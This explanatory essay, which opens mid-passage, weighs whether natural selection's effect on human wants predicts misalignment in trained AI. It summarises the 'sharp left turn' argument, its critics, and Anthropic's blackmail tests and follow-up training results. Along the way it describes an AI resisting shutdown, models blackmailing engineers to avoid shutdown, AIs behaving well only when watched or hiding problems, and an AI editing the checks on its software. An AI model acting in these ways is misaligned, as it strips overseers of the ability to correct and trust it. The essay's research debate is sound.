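People choose such a drug because of other things they want, and those wants may not favour reproduction either. If a pill could take away the longing for a baby, a woman who had decided against children but still felt that longing whenever she held a friend's newborn might well take it.

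## What the human case says about trained AI systems

People who take drugs to change their appetites do so for their health or looks, and hardly anyone would do it to leave more descendants. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), finds this worrying. He points out that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but feel no urge to replace their wants with the pursuit of fitness. If selection produces minds like this, trained AI systems may likewise not replace their own goals with their designers' aims.

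Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on examples, scores the results and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, a method called gradient descent. After enough repetitions the network does well on the examples, but nobody has written down what goals it should have. Researchers call a system "aligned" if it pursues the goals its designers intended.

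### The argument from evolution

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky are the president and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky made the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), and the two repeated it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It goes roughly like this:

1. For a very long time, natural selection kept whatever raised inclusive fitness.
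2. The people it produced want things like food, sex and status, and care little about fitness as such.
3. While people knew little and could do little, these wants led them to behave much as if they were pursuing fitness. Greater knowledge and better technology exposed the difference.
4. Training resembles selection, because both keep what scores well and neither settles what the resulting mind wants.
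5. A trained AI may therefore come to want things that merely went with a high score, and its designers may not find out until it is much more capable.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's conclusion that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default.

The claims about people are roughly right. But French families were already shrinking by 1800, long before modern contraception, so technology was not the only thing that exposed the difference between what selection favored and what people want. Most of the dispute is about whether training resembles selection and, if it does, how much that implies about trained AI systems.

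Yudkowsky argues that an AI's abilities carry over to new situations better than its aims because the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not unwanted aims (quoted in Steven Byrnes, 2025, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*). An engineer who is wrong about the strength of steel will see her bridge fall down. But if her employer hoped she would care about the public and she cares only about fame, nothing corrects her as long as the bridges stand.

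Soares adds that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable moves a system towards the aims its designers intended. People reached the moon without many generations of selection for good rocket engineers, but they did not start eating for the sake of their genes once they understood genetics.

Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to follow aims that the staff describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game and answers moral questions well. The company decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI learns to master subjects far outside its training. It still thinks well, but it now resists being shut down, because it could not get what it wants once switched off. Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn". He concedes that designers have a better chance than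 natural selection did, since they can foresee such problems and change the training. But in 2022 he saw no proposal that gave him much hope.

### Does training work like natural selection?

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, objects that selection and training change different things. Selection changes genes, which set up a brain, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genes once. In most animals, Pope says, everything the brain has learned is lost when the animal dies. Human culture preserves some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, that is about 120,000 adjustments per generation, so culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

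On this account, humans advanced suddenly because an enormous amount of learning had been going to waste. AI companies don't waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into training one large network and adjust its weights directly. Researchers have tried putting a learner inside a slower search, but in one such set-up the inner learner used only 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer search, and later work got about the same results with almost none of the computing. Pope compares evolution to a car maker whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, a failure from which other car makers have nothing to learn.

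Pope's objection about wants is probably more damaging. The argument from evolution treats people as if they had been trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one, but no one alive today grew up in the Pleistocene. A forager 50,000 years ago and an office worker today each learned from their own surroundings, so they are more like two separately trained systems than one system in two situations. Someone who grows up in a village and moves to a city at thirty is a closer match for a system trained in one environment and released into another.

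This objection applies well to learned wants, such as the wish for a small family. It applies less well to the liking for sweetness, which selection shaped when sugar was scarce and which people still have now that sugar is plentiful.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is not the best comparison. He prefers to compare genes with the program a researcher writes, and a person's lifetime of learning with training. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* also argues that brains resemble trained networks more than evolution does.

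Jan Kulveit (2023) doubts Pope's history in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, pointing out that animals pass on more than genes. The young imitate their parents, hormones affect them before birth, and beavers take over dams that earlier beavers built. In parts of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which should help with copying. If animals could already pass on what they learned, it is odd that humans still had so much to gain from it.

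Kulveit suggests that culture may have been the turning point. Once ideas spread from brain to brain faster than people forgot them, a second process of selection began, and its results did not have to serve the genes. To show how sudden such a change could be, he imagines a world where anyone who recites exactly the right 128 bits of information gains 50% in fitness. Parents could be excellent teachers for a million years and gain no fitness from it until someone found the right string.

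One reader replied that animals without language can pass on hardly any general knowledge about the world. Kulveit answered that language is the kind of invention that can arrive suddenly. Another reader doubted there was a sudden jump, because *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and began farming only about 12,000 years ago.

Kulveit is right that nobody understands these events well enough to rule out a sudden jump in AI. For the same reason, we can't use them to predict one.

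### Did natural selection fail with humans?

Kaj Sotala disputes the idea that selection had a single aim that people later abandoned. Fitness measures how strongly selection acts, and the traits that selection favours change with conditions. In some conditions, selection favours bacteria that make a poison and its antidote, and in others it favours bacteria that save energy by making neither. In humans, the gene variant linked to tuberculosis became more common in Europe and then rarer.

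Sotala also thinks that people's deeper wants have changed less than their behaviour. A tribal warrior would probably despise office work, but he might change his mind if he saw that it offered other ways to earn love and respect. If AI systems changed only in this way, we might be quite happy with the result.

The argument from evolution requires only that selection favoured a want because of its effects, and that the want is still there after the effects have changed. Selection need not have had one fixed target. Old wants can also lead to completely new behaviour. People have always feared disease, and in the twentieth century this fear helped lead them to wipe out smallpox.

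Sotala's point makes it harder to say how far AI systems will depart from their designers' aims. Designers can apply steady pressure towards one aim, but if what selection favoured kept changing, the human case cannot show how well that would work.

Jacob Cannell goes further and considers humans a success for their genes. There are about 8 billion people and perhaps 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, so we outnumber them by at least 25,000 to one. Cannell would also expect archaeologists to have found ruins of extinct intelligent species if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, but they have found none.

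But selection favours gene variants that do better than the alternatives, not large populations as such. If people with some variant have 1.9 surviving children each and everyone else has 1.7, the variant spreads while the population shrinks. Cannell's argument therefore has the same weakness as Laland and Brown's claim that population growth shows most modern behaviour to be adaptive.

Soares grants that most people care about having children, but he doubts that they care about genes. If children could replace their DNA with another material and live happily, few parents would feel that nearly everything of value had been lost. He also asks people to imagine an offer that someone who wanted only fitness would accept at once: to be killed and have their atoms used to build something that spreads their genes as effectively as possible.

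He thinks an AI could care about human welfare the way people care about fitness, as something that partly overlaps with its other wants. The overlap might look reassuring while the AI had few options. With more power, it could find ways to get the rest of what it wanted without the part that was good for us, much as people found ways to have sex without children.

How bad this would be depends partly on how many powerful AI systems there are. Cannell expects many, with aims that depart from ours in different directions, so that the departures largely cancel out. He accepts that the danger would be much greater if one system suddenly took over the world, which he compares to a medieval person acquiring powerful magic.

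However, averaging reduces only the errors that the systems do not share. Suppose a hundred systems of equal power each have some independent errors and one shared error from their common training data. Averaging makes the independent errors about a tenth as large, because the square root of 100 is 10, but leaves the shared error unchanged.

### A designer who goes away

To avoid the problems with evolution, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. She gave them brains that learn, along with inborn likes and dislikes such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tested the design in Africa, where it worked well, and then left.

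When Ev comes back in 2025, she finds people playing video games indoors, taking drugs to reduce the appetite she gave them and worrying about where Jupiter is in the sky. She might be pleased or horrified, depending on what she had hoped for. Byrnes thinks she would be surprised either way, because people kept inventing new things to choose from. He expects AI systems to surprise their programmers for the same reason.

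The story applies only to systems that can come up with ideas, pick out the good ones and keep building on them without help. In 2025 Byrnes thought the available systems could not do this to any significant degree. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so his judgement may be out of date.

Beren Millidge and Pope argue, against Soares, that aims should carry over further than abilities, because it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. A system that has learned what people want could likewise apply this knowledge to things it cannot yet do. Byrnes accepts the point for an AI firmly committed to doing what people want. He is less sure that the commitment would last as the AI discovers new options and new ways to think about old ones.

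Programmers can also watch what their systems do, an advantage that Ev gave up when she left. Byrnes considers this monitoring more important than testing before release, since no test can show how a mind will change over years of learning. He still leans towards pessimism, without much confidence. He mentions the alternative of giving AI systems social and moral feelings that we approve of and then accepting whatever they come to want, as people leave the future to their grandchildren without knowing what those grandchildren will do with it.

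### Responses to the book

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* revived the argument. Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, says one of the book's main claims is that we can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing how selection or training produced it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that a book with that title should be full of evidence that everyone will die, but isn't.

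*The Evolution Argument Sucks* likens using evolution to predict how AI systems will behave to using past wars to guess how many people will die in the next one. Past wars are a reasonable starting point, but once a war is under way, almost any direct information about it is more useful. Similarly, a comparison with evolution may have been worth something in 2005, but researchers can now study trained systems directly.

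The essay also argues that genes could hardly specify a brain that wants something as abstract as fitness no matter what environment it grows up in. Selection's failure to produce such a brain is therefore weak evidence about training, which adjusts the "brain" directly. The essay accepts only that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another, which is a much weaker conclusion than the book's.

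*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* suggests comparing AI systems with dogs. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and the surroundings they live in, much as AI companies choose the training data and what to reward. Dogs produce less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves do, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

According to the essay, training should work better than breeding because breeders have to wait for useful mutations, while gradient descent adjusts each weight. A trained network can also represent an idea like human welfare, which a dog's genes cannot. But a network may understand the idea without acting on it. The essay also admits that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners who played with them more.

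Breeding seems closer to training than natural selection is. But Soares's main worry is what happens when a system's abilities grow far beyond those it had in training, and dogs provide little evidence about that because no breed has become cleverer than its breeders.

Dan Hendrycks has made a separate argument, which Boudry and Friederich discuss in *The Selfish Machine*. He expects AI systems themselves to evolve by natural selection and so to acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. He could be right even if training were nothing like evolution, because the selection he describes depends on which systems survive and get copied.

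### Where the comparison is too gloomy and where it is too hopeful

In several ways, designers are better placed than natural selection was:

- They can choose the data and the rewards. Selection had no plan and acted on whatever conditions our ancestors happened to live in.
- They can test a system on situations that have never occurred. Selection could not remove a gull chick's preference for banded rods before there were any rods.
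- They can look inside a network, although their tools for understanding it are imperfect, and they can retrain it if they find a problem. A gene variant with a typical advantage takes hundreds of generations to become common.

Other differences make their task harder:

- An AI could gain new options much faster than people did. About 12,000 years passed between the first farms and today, and that was still too fast for genes to keep up.
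- An AI might behave well only because it expects its designers to be watching. Nobody could deceive natural selection, which depends on how many descendants people actually leave.
- A company can run many copies of one system, all with the same flaws. People vary, so some still have large families when most do not.
- Designers want things that are hard to score, such as honesty. If they reward answers that merely look honest, they may get a system that is good at looking honest.

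These differences can't be combined into a probability, because no one knows how much each one matters. For example, retraining could be a decisive advantage if designers notice problems early, but they may not know that a system needs retraining if it hides its problems.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has directly tested how far training carries over. In 2025 it reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down.

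In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. When they trained older Claude models on cases like those in the test, the models did better on the test but not in separate audits of their behaviour. Training a model to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas worked better. The model only gave advice in these conversations, but its own misconduct on the test fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

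Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on examples of good responses reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, and to 3% when the same responses included the ethical reasoning behind them. It also reports that about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice on dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test. According to Anthropic's summary, *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so on this test.

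These results are encouraging because the training changed behaviour in situations quite unlike those it covered. But a model that recognises a fictional dilemma as a test may behave better there than elsewhere. According to the essay on selective breeding, training can clearly link ideas about human welfare to a model's motivations, but making the link reliable in every domain is harder, and developers will probably need more techniques than they have now.

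Although training on cases like the test carried over too little, some training carries over too far. The same essay gives the example of "emergent misalignment", where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The essay notes that people's values do not usually change so drastically after a few recent rewards.

Nobody could have predicted from the history of contraception that training an AI on ethical reasoning would carry over better than training it on examples of good behaviour. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* argues that once you know even a little about how neural networks learn, the comparison with evolution is useless for predicting what they will do. This is mostly right for systems like today's.

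Soares is worried about systems that can do much more than today's. He wrote in 2022 that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expected systems to give them before the sharp left turn. He said he might change his mind if researchers came to understand intelligence better, or if AI passed certain levels of ability without such a turn, though he could not say in advance which levels. So tests on today's systems cannot settle the matter for him. But without such tests, his prediction relies heavily on evidence from a single species, and researchers disagree about what happened to it.

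The human case is useful for deciding what to test in AI systems. Lottery winners, who could buy more of what was already for sale, did not have fewer children. The clearest break between what people want and what natural selection favors came when contraception let people have sex without reproducing. According to *Against "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the book's core argument is that smarter minds get many new options, which weaken early attempts to control them. If AI systems are like people in this respect, the number of new options matters less than whether any of them lets an AI score well without doing what its designers wanted. Suppose a company rewards an AI for writing software that passes a set of checks. The company would learn little about what the AI wants by giving it harder programming problems. It would learn more by letting the AI edit the checks and seeing whether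 it still makes the software work.
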